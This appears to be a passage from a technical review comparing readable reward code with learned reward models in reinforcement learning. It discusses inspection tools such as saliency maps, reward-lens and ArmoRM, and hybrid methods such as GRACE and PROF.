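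Very uneven rewards are another problem. Once the drawer is wide open, the cabinet program's reward comes almost entirely from its opening term, so its correlation with any other reward depends mostly on the steps after that point. All the steps in the comparison also come from a single training run, so they leave out states that the policy never reached. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also compare two reward functions. It avoids the first two problems because it ranks whole attempts, but it still depends on which attempts the reviewer includes.

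### The case for learned reward models

Readable reward code is of little use if nobody can specify what it should reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a stable running gait is hard to specify mathematically. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like, which briefly frightens the passenger without putting the car in danger. People can recognise such moments in a recording, and a network trained on their judgements might learn to recognise them too, whereas a programmer would have to find a formula for them.

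Learned reward models can also be partly inspected. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, and deliberately altered inputs to find which features a learned reward depended on. Some of those features were surprising. However, these methods were poor at predicting whether the reward would work in a new environment, because the reward model's output could change a lot while a policy trained on it still did well. Reading reward code is similarly limited as a way to predict whether a reward will work in a new environment.

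Another approach is to make the learned reward simpler. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes adding shaping that doesn't change the best policy, then plotting the resulting reward, which may be easier to understand. Researchers have also learned rewards as decision trees, which people can follow step by step. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that such simpler forms can reduce performance, and instead explains the reward after training. It also cites earlier tests of how well explanations work and how much mental effort they take, but those tests covered only linear rewards (weighted sums).

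The most detailed inspection tools are for reward models that score text written by language models. The last layer of such a model computes the score as a weighted sum of the model's internal values. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses those weights to trace how much each part of the network contributed to the score. It was tested on two widely available reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers for each. The contributions are a little like the terms in reward code, but they are unnamed, and a person still has to work out what each one responds to.

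*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, still describes most reward models as black boxes. One exception is ArmoRM, which gives separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. These scores make part of the model readable, but only for the qualities its designers chose in advance. Other models write out reasons for their scores, but it is uncertain whether those reasons reflect how the models reached the scores.

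### Combining code and learning

GRACE combines the two approaches by learning from demonstrations and expressing the result as code. Its language model gets no description of the task and has to infer what the expert was trying to do. PROF gives its language model both an expert's recording and a task description. Both methods produce a program that people can read and edit, but the program can contain only what the model managed to put into code. Calling such a program verifiable is an overstatement if it means that a reader can confirm the program is right. The spin penalty was readable and ran without errors, but at high speeds it did the opposite of what its name suggests.

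A reward program could also call a learned model for the part that nobody can write as code. For a running robot, for instance, code could handle speed and joint limits while a network trained on human judgements scores the gait. A reviewer could see the gait score's weight in the code, which could also limit the score's influence, but would have to test the network separately.

Reward code on a real robot often depends on a learned component. In the hardware test of Language to Rewards, the planner used object positions estimated by a camera-based detector. The reward term for the distance between hand and object is easy to read, but its value is only as reliable as the detector's estimates.
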